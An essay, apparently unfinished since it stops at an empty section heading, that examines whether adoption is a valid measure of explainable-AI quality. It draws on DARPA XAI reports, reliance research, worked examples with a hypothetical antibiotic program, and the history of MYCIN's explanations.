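# Adoption as a Test of Explainable AI, and Whether Shallow Explanations Are Enough to Win It

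## The proposal to judge explanations by adoption

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system does, or an account of how it works. Some researchers build systems simple enough for a person to follow, while others add an explaining component to a system that nobody can follow directly. Demand for explanations grew with machine learning. A manager can look at a simple statistical model, see which factors count and how heavily, and defend the result to a board or a regulator. The manager can't do this with a large neural network, because it is a mass of numbers that no reader can interpret.

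Suppose a program uses a patient's record and laboratory results to recommend an antibiotic to a hospital doctor. A global explanation would describe how the program ranks antibiotics in general. A local explanation would cover a single recommendation, for instance that the program did not recommend penicillin because the record lists an allergy. Either kind takes effort to build and time to read, and the developers will want to know whether it is any good. One suggestion is to judge it by whether doctors adopt the program.

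### The passage and its source

The proposal to judge explainable AI (XAI) by adoption comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), a report on measurement for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. Section 6.3, near the end, covers how to evaluate the "work system", meaning the people, the AI and the task together, by what they achieve jointly. The report first covers conventional measures, such as comparing productivity with current practice or counting how many cases a user must work through to reach a set standard. It then suggests that "the most powerful and direct way" to evaluate a work system with XAI may be to see how easy or difficult it is to get prospective users to adopt it.

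They support this with a historical example. The developers of early medical diagnosis systems realised that doctors would not take a diagnosis on faith, and this led to the first AI systems with explanations. The authors add that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations, in the sense that they will be willing to adopt a system that has "XAI" (quotation marks in the original) or will prefer it to one without.

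Hoffman and colleagues offer no data for any of this, and they hedge it with "perhaps" and "may." They propose adoption as a test of a whole work system that includes explanations, which is a weaker claim than that adoption tests the explanations themselves. But their report is about how to tell whether an explainable system is any good, so most readers will apply the proposal to the explanations.

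The passage ends by appealing to a 2003 report on trust in automation by Adams, Bruyn and Houde, who advocated measures of "choice behavior". *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a companion report for the same programme, describes one possible measure, in which the researcher asks people which of two systems they would prefer to use. But Adams and colleagues wanted to measure trust, which is different from how well people perform with a system.

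*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of the 2018 report, keeps the whole passage with small changes. "Adopt" becomes "adopt and use", so a hospital that bought the antibiotic program but never used it would no longer count. The system that has "XAI" becomes one that has an XAI capability. The journal version adds no new evidence for the proposal, but elsewhere it adds a caution that people may say they are satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

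The story about doctors has less evidence behind it than its place in the argument suggests. Hoffman and colleagues quote it from page 904 of a conference paper, and the sentence does appear there. The paper, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), is about Full Spectrum Command, a training game in which a US Army officer commands a company of about 120 simulated soldiers. After a mission, the player can click on a soldier and ask ready-made questions about what the platoon was doing. The paper mentions doctors only in its review of related work, in a few lines on Mycin, a 1970s medical program that never went into routine clinical use. Van Lent and colleagues cite a 1976 book for Mycin itself, but give neither figures nor a reference for the doctors' reluctance. They report a belief among developers about doctors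 accepting a diagnosis, which is not the same as adopting a system.

The same paper does report that about 20% of the instructors on the Army's course for infantry captains were using the game, and van Lent and colleagues expected more to follow as the school acquired computers with suitable graphics cards and trained more instructors. The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, and 60% of the soldiers thought it had high training value, but the results included nothing about the explanations. So the source of the proposal gives no evidence linking explanations to adoption, even for its own system.

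### The measures that adoption would compete with

Most of the 2018 report is about other measures. It rests on a simple model in which good explanations satisfy users, satisfied users form a better mental model (their own understanding of the system), and a better mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Because each step can fail, the report calls for a measure of each, and another of the curiosity that makes people ask for explanations.

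| Measure | How researchers take it | With the antibiotic program |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness of the explanation | Researchers who did not build the system go through a yes/no checklist | Does the text have enough detail? |
| User satisfaction | Users rate the explanation after working with the system | The doctor rates how complete and useful it seemed |
| Mental model | Users predict, draw or describe how the system works | The doctor predicts which drug the program will pick for the next patient |
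| Curiosity | Users tick their reasons for asking for an explanation | The recommendation surprised the doctor |
| Trust | Users answer questions, ideally more than once, about whether they trust the outputs and would follow them | The doctor answers after each batch of patients |
| Joint performance | Researchers record what the user and the system achieve together | How many patients get the right drug, and how fast |

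Hoffman and colleagues supply a ready-made checklist or questionnaire for each of goodness, satisfaction, curiosity and trust. They list eleven methods for mental models, with their strengths and weaknesses. They place adoption under joint performance but give no instrument for measuring it and no unit for quantifying how "easy or difficult" it is.

It is also an odd fit there, because a hospital can adopt the antibiotic program while its patients do no better. A year later, Mueller and colleagues, who include three of the 2018 report's four authors, favoured a different measure. They suggest that the clearest sign of an effective explanation may be that the person and the system perform better together when the explanation is present. They say this could happen because the doctor understands the program better and so uses it properly, or because the doctor trusts it more accurately, leaving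 it the easy cases and checking those where it is likely to fail. They concede that performance cannot be the measure in every case. For example, an explanation of a credit score might lead someone to change their financial habits, which an experimenter would struggle to observe.

Strictly, the two reports do not contradict each other, since one is about evaluating a work system and the other about evaluating an explanation. But only performance is direct evidence of whether the explanation had any effect. The 2018 report mentions the comparison that would isolate that effect, in which the same system runs with its explanations "hobbled". In both versions, Hoffman and colleagues ask for several measures at once rather than any single one.

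### Adoption, acceptance and reliance

Research on this subject uses several words loosely, and several disputes depend on what those words mean. *Adoption* means that a person or an organisation chooses to start using a system or to go on using it. For example, a hospital adopts the antibiotic program by licensing it, and a doctor adopts it by continuing to use it on the ward. *Acceptance of advice* means following one particular recommendation. A doctor who consults the program every day but overrules it half the time has fully adopted it but accepts only half its advice. Acceptance doesn't imply approval either. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Many researchers write "adopt" for both adoption and acceptance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026),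 a review of 22 experiments, uses it for accepting single pieces of advice, so a finding about "adoption" in this literature may not concern anyone's decision to use a system.

*Intention to use* is a person's stated willingness to use a system, which researchers collect by questionnaire. A doctor who ticks "I would use this program" has not yet used it. Asking people which of two systems they would prefer gives the same kind of evidence, unless they then have to use the one they choose.

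Acceptance is fairly easy to measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common ways. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their first answer to match the advice. The "weight of advice" suits numerical answers and records how far people move towards it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the doctor first plans a 500 mg dose, the program recommends 1,000 mg, and the doctor settles on 750 mg, the weight is 0.5. Neither number depends on whether the advice was right.

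*Appropriate reliance* means following the program when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to count the cases of right and wrong advice separately, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI. Suppose two doctors each disagree at first with the antibiotic program over 30 patients, and the program is right about 20 of them. Both doctors switch to the program's choice in 18 of the 20 cases where it is right, but the first also switches in 9 of the 10 cases where it is wrong, while the second does so in only 1. The first doctor accepts 90% of the advice and the second 63%, yet the second relies on the program far more appropriately. According to Raees and Papangelis, recent experiments suggest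 that scores on trust questionnaires do not show whether people's reliance is appropriate either.

### Shallow, placebo and faithful explanations

Hoffman and colleagues do not define "shallow" in their remark about users. A *shallow explanation* can be defined as one that gives little information about how the system reached its output. If the antibiotic program explains its choice with the words "based on several years of data", the statement is true but barely helps the doctor judge the choice.

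*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), a later paper by a team that includes three of the same authors, offers a finer scale, with seven levels based on how much an explanation helps a user make sense of the AI. Level 1 shows which features the system looked at, and level 2 adds examples it got right. Level 3 gives examples of failures, level 4 the system's decision rules, and level 5 the reasons for its failures. At level 6 the user can explore what would have changed the output, and at level 7 the user and the system correct each other. The bottom two levels, which the paper describes as cues and hints, come close to what "shallow" seems to mean. They were common in research at the time. Of eleven systems from the early phase of the DARPA programme, five offered nothing above level 1.

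Full Spectrum Command shows that an explanation can be detailed but shallow. Its soldiers could report that clearing a building meant securing the perimeter and then assaulting. They could not tell the player why the perimeter came first, because the developers had given the game the steps but not the reasons for them. Van Lent and colleagues called this lack of depth the explanations' fundamental limitation.

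A *placebo explanation* is even shallower. It has the form of an explanation but contains no information, as in "the program recommends this drug because its analysis selected this drug." Experimenters use placebo explanations as medical researchers use sugar pills, to find out how much of an effect comes from giving any explanation at all, regardless of its content.

A *faithful explanation* correctly describes what the system computed. Faithfulness does not depend on depth. "Based on several years of data" may be perfectly faithful, while a long and plausible story about the patient's kidneys may have no connection with the program's calculation. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* concedes that an easily understood account of a complicated system may misrepresent it to some degree. Faithful answers can also embarrass a system's makers. Early versions of Full Spectrum Command also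 answered questions about smaller units, but the developers removed those answers, partly to keep players' attention on the platoons and partly because the answers exposed behaviour that broke Army doctrine.

### Two claims that pull against each other

The 2018 passage raises the questions of whether adoption is a valid measure of how good a system's explanations are, and whether shallow explanations get systems adopted. Validity here means construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. One objection to using adoption as a measure is that it also depends on factors such as price and habit. Another arises from the passage itself, because if shallow explanations lead to adoption, then adoption is a poor guide to the quality of explanations.

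The closer the adoption rates for deep and shallow explanations are, the less can be inferred from adoption about the explanations. Suppose 100 hospitals consider the antibiotic program with deep, faithful explanations, and another 100 consider the same program with shallow ones. If 70 adopt the deep version and 10 the shallow one, the odds are seven to one that a hospital that adopted the program saw the deep explanations. If the figures are 70 and 65, the odds fall to 14 to 13, barely better than even.

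Hoffman and colleagues tested whether their own satisfaction questionnaire could be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They had experts write good explanations of three familiar technologies and wrote deliberately bad ones themselves, including one that began "Cell phones can provide good directions because they have really accurate maps". Eight volunteers gave the good explanations an average score of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The gap was large but just missed the usual threshold of statistical significance because the group was so small, so the result is slight evidence that the questionnaire scores tend to separate good explanations from bad. Adoption would fail the same test if many users adopt a system with shallow explanations as readily as one with deep ones.

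How badly the adoption test would fail depends on details that the passage leaves open. The passage refers only to "many users," so adoption might still be informative among the more demanding ones. The passage also suggests that people may prefer a system with shallow explanations to one with none, in which case adoption could show that an explanation is present but not whether it is good. Adoption might also remain a fair measure of the antibiotic program as a whole, including its accuracy and convenience, while revealing little about its explanations.

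A more ambitious defence starts from the view of Hoffman and colleagues that what counts as an explanation depends on the user's needs, knowledge and goals. If a single line is all that a busy doctor needs, it is a good explanation for that doctor, however shallow. But someone would have to show that the line does serve the doctor, for example by checking whether the doctor still catches the program's mistakes. The 2023 scale comes with a warning that explanations at its bottom two levels may raise trust that is not always appropriate. A doctor who trusts the program too much will adopt it at least as readily as one who trusts it for good reason.

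## Does adoption measure the quality of an explanation?

Hoffman and colleagues state their proposal without arguing for it. A defender could supply an argument like this:

1. Explanations exist to serve the people who use a system.
2. People adopt a system if it serves them, and only if it does.
3. Adoption therefore shows whether the explanations serve.

The words "only if" are needed to conclude that an adopted program is good. Suppose doctors adopt every program that serves them but also some that don't. A program they refuse must then have failed them, but one they adopt could be good or bad.

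### The case for watching what people do

A doctor can give an explanation full marks on a questionnaire without giving anything up. To adopt the antibiotic program, the hospital has to pay for a licence and training, and the doctor has to spend time on the program with every patient. People who have to spend that money and time have a much stronger reason to ask whether the program is worth it than people filling in a questionnaire for an experimenter.

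Adoption also reflects things that an experimenter may forget to measure. An explanation that improves prescribing slightly but takes four minutes to read could do well in a laboratory, where participants have nothing else to do, and fail on a busy ward. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) add in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that people will not use an explanation they dislike, even if it benefits them.

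So anyone who wants explanations to do some good has to care about adoption. But adoption is only a condition for that benefit. Patients have to take a medicine before it can work, but counting how many take it doesn't show whether it works.

### Whom an explanation serves

People other than users also need explanations. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know what it was trying to do, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. An explanation that suits one of them may be useless to the others, and neither the developer nor the court chose to buy the car.

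*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "imposed users" for people affected by a system's decisions, such as a loan applicant rejected by a bank's program. The applicant may need an explanation more than the loan officer does, to correct an error or to do better next time. But the bank decides whether to adopt the program, and it might prefer vague explanations if they lead to fewer appeals.

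A worse problem, even when the user is the only person concerned, is that a good explanation of a bad system should put people off using it. Gilpin and colleagues describe a program that looks for cancer in medical images but has learned to rely on the hospital's name on the image. An explanation that highlights the name is accurate and shows that the program's evidence is worthless, so a hospital that sees it should reject the program. One item on Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction questionnaire asks whether the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the tool and when not to. This explanation does, but it would fail the adoption test.

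Davis and colleagues outline an experiment that avoids the problem but still has people choose between systems. The experimenter offers participants two programs, showing some participants only the programs' outputs and others the explanations as well. The experimenter records how often each group picks the program that does better on new cases. A good explanation leads people to pick the better program more often, whereas a merely appealing one makes them like both programs more without helping them choose the better one.

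### Who adopts, and for what reasons

People can only restrict themselves to systems that serve them if they can tell which ones do. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image-recognition programs, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, when those explanations should have made them suspicious. They still preferred a program with explanations to one without.

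The people who read the explanations also need to be the ones who choose whether to adopt the system. Hoffman and colleagues open their report with executives who have to approve a system, but an executive may never see it in use. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) lists cutting costs as a motive for adopting AI to assist decisions, along with making decisions better and more objective. A hospital manager could license the antibiotic program to save money on drugs without reading any of its explanations.

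The doctors would then have to use it. As Raees and Papangelis point out, people may have to rely on a system they do not trust very much. A doctor who opens the program only because the hospital checks the logs may not be considering its advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that a person makes their own prediction and consults the AI's recommendation before deciding, and says that reliance is hard to conceive of otherwise, but compulsory use guarantees neither step.

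The argument also draws a conclusion about explanations from the adoption of whole systems. This works only if differences in adoption come from differences in the explanations, which is rarely safe to assume. A hospital's choice of the antibiotic program may depend on its accuracy, its price, whether it fits into the ward round, and who is liable if a patient dies after a doctor overrules it. Gilpin and colleagues add that people come to trust a system partly because other experts appear to trust it or because the interface is well designed, and that marketing can lead an organisation to trust a system that does not deserve it.

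Statisticians call it confounding when several causes vary together, so that the result can't be attributed to any one of them. If the version with explanations is also newer and more accurate than its rival, its popularity is weak evidence of how good the explanations are.

An adoption rate is hard to interpret on its own. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a carpal tunnel surgeon with a success rate below 90% might be in trouble, while a spinal surgeon with a 90% success rate would seem a miracle worker. Similarly, a 40% adoption rate could be impressive for an expensive program that changes everyone's routine but disappointing for a free one that doesn't.

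These are failures of construct validity. Price and liability affect adoption, and adoption also combines qualities of an explanation that should be measured separately. The satisfaction questionnaire in the 2018 report has separate items on understanding, detail, completeness and usefulness, but a hospital's decision to adopt or reject a system doesn't show which of these the explanation had.

Hoffman and colleagues could reply that nobody can neatly separate the performance of an explainable system from that of its user, and accuracy and fit with the ward round do belong to the work system they proposed to test. But a vendor's discount or an order from hospital management can raise adoption without making doctors and the program work better together. Adoption is therefore a contaminated measure even of the work system, though it measures the work system better than it measures the explanations.

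### Holding the system fixed

The standard remedy for confounding is to keep the system the same and vary the explanation at random. Forty wards could receive the same antibiotic program on the same terms, and a coin toss could decide whether each ward's copy shows explanations. Accuracy, price and liability would then be the same for both groups, so any difference in take-up too large to be chance would come from the explanations. Some experimenters have measured take-up this way.

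Davis and colleagues call a design of this kind the gold standard for evaluating explanations, although they want it to measure how well people perform a task. The main comparison is between people who see only the program's output and people who also see its explanations. They suggest also measuring the person alone and the program alone, for context. In one experiment they cite, participants named tree species from a photograph of a single leaf. People who saw only the program's answers did about as well as the program, which Davis and colleagues take as a sign that these participants trusted it too much. People who also saw explanations did better than both the program alone and the people who saw only its answers.

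Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put the same idea formally. Each combination of a decision and a true state of the world gets a score. If the researcher assigns explanations at random, then:

value of the explanation = average score with it − average score without it

An explanation's value can be negative, and it depends on who is reading. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation that a program computes from the case and its own output, because the reasoner has already extracted everything useful from both. If the antibiotic program's explanation cites an allergy in the record, the ideal doctor has already taken the allergy into account. Explanations can help only because real doctors miss things, and one that helps a tired junior doctor may be useless to a specialist with time to read the record.

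Randomising is practical when the explanation comes from a separate component that the experimenter can switch off. If the program is simple enough to follow directly, removing the explanation means replacing the program. Randomising also requires many hospitals if the question is whether hospitals buy the program, because each hospital makes only one decision.

Even a randomised trial would show only whether an explanation changed people's behaviour, not how. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the system as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences or knowledge. Persuasion in this sense can be innocent, since it includes leaving out detail that nobody could follow. But if explanations raised adoption in a trial,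 it could be because doctors had learned something about the program or only because the text sounded competent.

A thought experiment by Schuff and colleagues shows that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the system it explains. Suppose an explanation is faithful and convinces the system's users. If the system is replaced with one that works differently and the explanation is kept word for word, it is just as convincing but no longer faithful. Showing users the text and recording whether they find it convincing could not detect the change.

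Measuring decisions does not completely solve this problem. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with a program's help. Highlighting the words that mattered to the program improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words improved it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights contain no information about the program's reasoning. A likely reason they helped is that people are poor at spotting fake reviews, and the highlights made them more willing to follow the program.

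### Acceptance and right decisions: a worked example

An explanation can lead doctors to accept more recommendations but make worse decisions. For example, suppose the antibiotic program makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and doctors who decide alone are right half the time. Suppose also that a doctor who rejects a recommendation has an even chance of choosing well, whether the recommendation was right or wrong, since more than one drug may suit a patient.

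Without explanations, the doctors can't tell which recommendations are right, so they accept right and wrong ones at the same rate of 60%. They accept 48 of the 80 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. They decide alone for the other 40 patients and get 20 right, which makes 48 + 20 = 68 right decisions in total.

Explanation X is a confident sentence that appears under every recommendation. It raises doctors' acceptance of both right and wrong advice to 80%. Explanation Y lists the laboratory results and allergies that the program used, so a doctor can notice when a result is out of date. With Y, doctors accept 70% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice.

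| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Overall acceptance | Right decisions after rejecting advice | Right decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60% | 20 of 40 | 68 |
| Explanation X | 64 | 16 | 80% | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| Explanation Y | 56 | 4 | 60% | 20 of 40 | 76 |

Doctors accept the most advice with X but make the best decisions with Y. They accept 60% of the advice with Y, the same share as with no explanation, so a researcher who recorded only acceptance would conclude that Y had no effect. But Y cut the number of wrong recommendations that doctors followed from 12 to 4.

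X improves decisions too, even though it teaches the doctors nothing. The program is right more often than they are, so following it more often helps, whatever the reason. Each piece of right advice that a doctor accepts adds half a right decision compared with deciding alone, and each piece of wrong advice takes half away:

right decisions = 50 + (right advice accepted − wrong advice accepted) / 2

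By this formula, doctors who accepted all of the program's advice would make 80 right decisions, more than with X or Y. So the number of right decisions doesn't reliably measure the quality of an explanation either. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an explanation can raise accuracy solely by making people follow more advice. Davis and colleagues observe that in such a case the explanation may help, but the program may do best alone, which is a reason to consider automating the task.

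The difference between X and Y matters more when the program gets worse. Suppose it moves to a hospital with different bacteria and is right only half the time, while the doctors keep accepting advice at the same rates. They now make 50 right decisions with X, as many as they would with no program, and an average of 62.5 with Y. At these acceptance rates, Y leads to more right decisions than X when the program is right less than about 86% of the time, and more than accepting all the advice when it is right less than about 73% of the time. Above 86%, X leads to more right decisions than Y, even though only Y helps doctors tell right advice from wrong.

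Schoeffer and colleagues work out the range of accuracy possible at a given rate of acceptance when there are only two options, so that rejecting wrong advice is always right. The figures here are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If a program is right in 7 cases out of 10 and people follow it in 7, they may get anything from 4 to all 10 decisions right, depending on which recommendations they reject. Schoeffer and colleagues also imagine people who accept half of the same program's advice blindly and are right half the time. One explanation cuts acceptance to 30% and another raises it to 90%, and both lift accuracy to 60%. At 30% acceptance, people follow only correct advice but reject four of every seven correct recommendations. At 90%, they follow all the wrong advice and reject only correct advice.

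An explanation can also make people more likely to follow wrong advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot in which 121 people decided whether to lend money, with advice from a program that was wrong about 4 of the 12 applications. Participants who also saw the financial return that the program predicted from each choice tended to follow its advice more often, and the increase was largest where the advice was wrong.

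### Acceptance as the aim of research

Researchers measure adoption once a system exists, but they have also used it as a reason for building explanations in the first place. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) takes its title from an imaginary researcher who says that a neural network can detect cancer but that doctors will insist on knowing why. Hoffman and colleagues told the same story about reluctant doctors a year later.

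Lipton objects that the sentence can't provide a foundation for a field, because researchers can't tell from a doctor's refusal what the doctor would accept. They would have to find out what people want, whether the demand is reasonable, and whether anyone can meet it. In Lipton's example of automated lending, if people demanded that whatever decides on loans must understand what a loan is, no technique for explaining a standard machine-learning model could satisfy them, because the model has no such understanding. According to Lipton, few researchers had asked these questions, and many papers called their methods interpretable without defining the word.

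A doctor's decision to adopt a program does not show which want the program satisfied. The doctor may have wanted to check its reasoning, or to have something to point to if a patient sued. Adoption therefore doesn't settle what doctors want, though someone who favours the adoption test might answer that researchers needn't define this if doctors can simply take the program or leave it. If doctors demand something that no explanation can supply and then adopt the program anyway, they have either dropped the demand or wrongly come to believe that the program meets it. Only in the second case would the explanation have led to adoption, and it would have done so through deception.

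Lipton's point is therefore a stronger argument against treating acceptance as the goal than against using adoption as one measurement among several, which is all that Hoffman and colleagues ask for. Lipton does not report what doctors want either, and recommends inviting them into the discussion.

Davis and colleagues argue that people normally come to trust a system by using it and finding it reliable. They worry that an explanation designed to maximise trust may bypass that process and hide what the system can really do. They call this a form of "metric hacking", meaning that the score rises without any improvement in what it was supposed to measure.

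Davis and colleagues also trace the habit of using trust as a measure. Early researchers on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, tested which explanations made consumers accept more suggestions. A later project aimed to make people trust an automatic home heating system enough to stop interfering with it. Davis and colleagues conclude that people who advocate measuring trust want others to adopt the models they build. On that view, a good explanation is by definition one that makes adoption more likely, so adoption can never be the wrong measure of an explanation's quality.

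Their paper is a position statement, and they only suspect that explanations designed this way mislead people. They also focus mainly on trust, which developers can inflate more easily than they can get a hospital to sign a contract. Still, the same mechanism applies to adoption. Explanation X would be easier to write than Y, and a company that rewarded its developers for acceptance would get X.

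Herman points out that researchers publish the methods that score best with human judges and that others then copy them. If judges favour explanations that match their expectations, the field can drift towards persuasion even while everyone involved is trying to be helpful. One of Herman's remedies is to split the work into two steps. Developers would first produce the most faithful explanation that the format allows and check it against the system without consulting users. They would then simplify it for its readers, so that anyone could compare the two versions and see how much faithfulness was lost.

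### Continued use as a harder test

The best case for adoption as a measure rests on whether people keep using a system, since first uptake is weak evidence. A hospital may buy the antibiotic program after a good demonstration, but a doctor who has used it for a year has seen what happened to the patients. A confidently worded explanation is unlikely to outweigh a run of failures. Davis and colleagues similarly accept trust as a measure in studies that follow a whole system over time in real use.

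The worked example shows how strong this reply can be. Without an explanation, 12 of the 60 recommendations that doctors accept are wrong (20%), compared with 16 of 80 with X (also 20%) and 4 of 60 with Y (about 7%). A doctor who learned how each accepted recommendation turned out would see the same error rate with X as with no explanation. The difference between X and Y would begin to stand out from chance after about 50 accepted recommendations with each. Doctors could therefore learn from experience that X does not help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones, which the acceptance rate would not show.

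However, most doctors would never use both versions. A doctor who has only X compares the program with having no program, and has a strong reason to keep it because she makes 74 right decisions with it and 50 without it. Doctors who have only Y, or the program with no explanation, also have a strong reason to keep what they have, so all three versions pass the test of continued use. This is a harder test for the program, but it can separate good explanations from bad only where users can try more than one kind, or can turn the explanations off and keep the program.

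Users also have to see the outcomes, but they often see only some of them. Jakubik and colleagues note that people making real decisions see the result of the option they chose and never the result of the other. A bank that refuses an applicant does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid. A lending program that refused far too many people could look excellent to the bank for years, because hardly any of its borrowers would default. Guo and colleagues give a medical example with the same gap, in which a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. Only the biopsy reveals whether the patient has the disease, and a decision not to do one gets the same score whether the patient is ill or healthy. If explanations led doctors to skip necessary biopsies, few of the mistakes would be visible.

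Forecasts are a better case for the reply. A farmer who checks a rain forecast sees the next day whether it was right, even if the farmer didn't believe it. A doctor using the antibiotic program falls between the farmer and the bank. The doctor finds out within days whether the infection has cleared, but some infections clear despite the wrong drug and some persist despite the right one, so the doctor learns only a little about the program from each patient. If the program's errors are rare, a doctor may need years to notice a pattern in them.

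Finally, adoption can measure the quality of an explanation only if people are free to stop using the program. A hospital that has reorganised its prescribing around the program and trained all its staff on it would find it expensive to remove, so its doctors may keep using it long after they stop reading the explanations.

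## Doctors and the first medical expert systems

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that did much the same job as the imaginary antibiotic program. It recommended drugs for patients with bacteria in the blood or with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge explicitly and applies it to new cases, and it could show doctors the reasons for its advice. The story about doctors who would not accept a diagnosis without an explanation goes back to MYCIN. If the story is right, doctors should have been readier to use MYCIN than earlier programs, which could not explain their advice, but no hospital ever used it routinely.

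### How MYCIN reached and explained its advice

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules that its builders had collected from experts. According to one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). MYCIN gave a conclusion less certainty if the rule's conditions were themselves uncertain, and several rules with the same conclusion could increase its certainty.

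MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, by searching for rules whose conclusions would help. If MYCIN had no information on one of a rule's conditions, checking that condition became a new goal, often with further rules. MYCIN prompted the doctor for any facts that no rule could supply.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces part of a MYCIN consultation about an organism grown from a patient's blood. One of the rules for identifying the organism, Rule 003, depends on which family of bacteria it belongs to. Rule 037 can help determine the family if the organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped and can grow with or without oxygen, and if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. MYCIN has already established the first three conditions. It has no rule for the fourth, so it prompts the doctor to say whether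 the infection was hospital-acquired.

Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays Rule 037 in English and lists the three conditions it has established separately from the one still open. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN goes up a level, showing that it is trying to determine the family because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism.

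The command HOW traces MYCIN's reasoning in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its basis. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites Rule 027, which gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8. When the doctor asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

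MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of every goal, the rules it had tried for each, and the reason any rule had failed. When it had not reached a conclusion, it could use this record to show what had blocked the relevant rules. Doctors could also type questions in English, such as which drugs it would consider for *E. coli*. MYCIN's builders admit in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that this feature was not very robust and that new users took some time to learn how to phrase their questions.

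MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they displayed the rules it had actually applied. They were also not especially shallow, since a display of decision rules reaches level 4 on the seven-level scale from *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*.

However, MYCIN could not explain why its rules were true. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) gives the example of a rule that recommends two drugs together against a dangerous bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The rule omits the reason for combining the drugs, which is that they reinforce each other, a fact that a specialist would know but a novice would not. MYCIN's builders had written the rules for efficiency and often left out causes that the program did not need to reach the right answer.

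Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that stored causes and adjusted the depth of its explanations to the user. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. Someone at level 3 who asked how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones was told in two steps that the glands raise the level of calcium in the blood and that the calcium leads to stones. If the user asked for more detail, the prototype added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. The two-step answer is shallow on purpose and may be all that such a user wants, but Wallis and Shortliffe report no test of the prototype with doctors. They do report that people seldom used one feature of MYCIN, which summarized several rules at once when the user typed a number after WHY to set the level of detail.

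### Where the explanations came from

In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's builders recall a more gradual process than the story about reluctant doctors suggests. They no longer remember when anyone first proposed that MYCIN should be transparent. The first version of its explanations was partly a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the builders, had added a command called RULE, which displayed MYCIN's current rule in the programming language LISP. At weekly meetings, project members noticed that displaying the rule in English would partly explain to a doctor why MYCIN was asking a question, so they wrote a translator. This was still MYCIN's only form of explanation when the first journal article about it appeared in 1973.

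An essay by G. Anthony Gorry, published at about the same time, greatly influenced the group. Gorry had worked on a program at MIT that gave advice on kidney failure. Gorry argued that if experts were to use and improve such a program directly, it would have to explain its reasons in terms they understood, so that they could correct its mistakes. This argument is as much about maintaining a program as about winning doctors over. The Stanford group found the need for explanations "immediately intuitive" and extended the argument to the doctors who would eventually use MYCIN. Over the next two years, Randall Davis replaced RULE with WHY and added HOW.

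The builders wanted doctors to accept their programs from early on, but by their account, no doctor's refusal prompted the work. They were convinced that earlier programs, which relied on statistics alone, had failed with doctors largely because they could not explain their conclusions. They had not tested this belief, and they admit that they could not prove it without a controlled study in a clinic, and that they relied on their intuitions and asked others to believe them.

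The builders eventually listed five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Some of these have little to do with adoption. For example, an explanation that helps a programmer find a faulty rule is useful even if no doctor ever reads it. Persuasion also had a more serious purpose than sales, because doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do with a program's advice and need to understand it well enough to accept that responsibility.

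### Good advice that stayed in the laboratory

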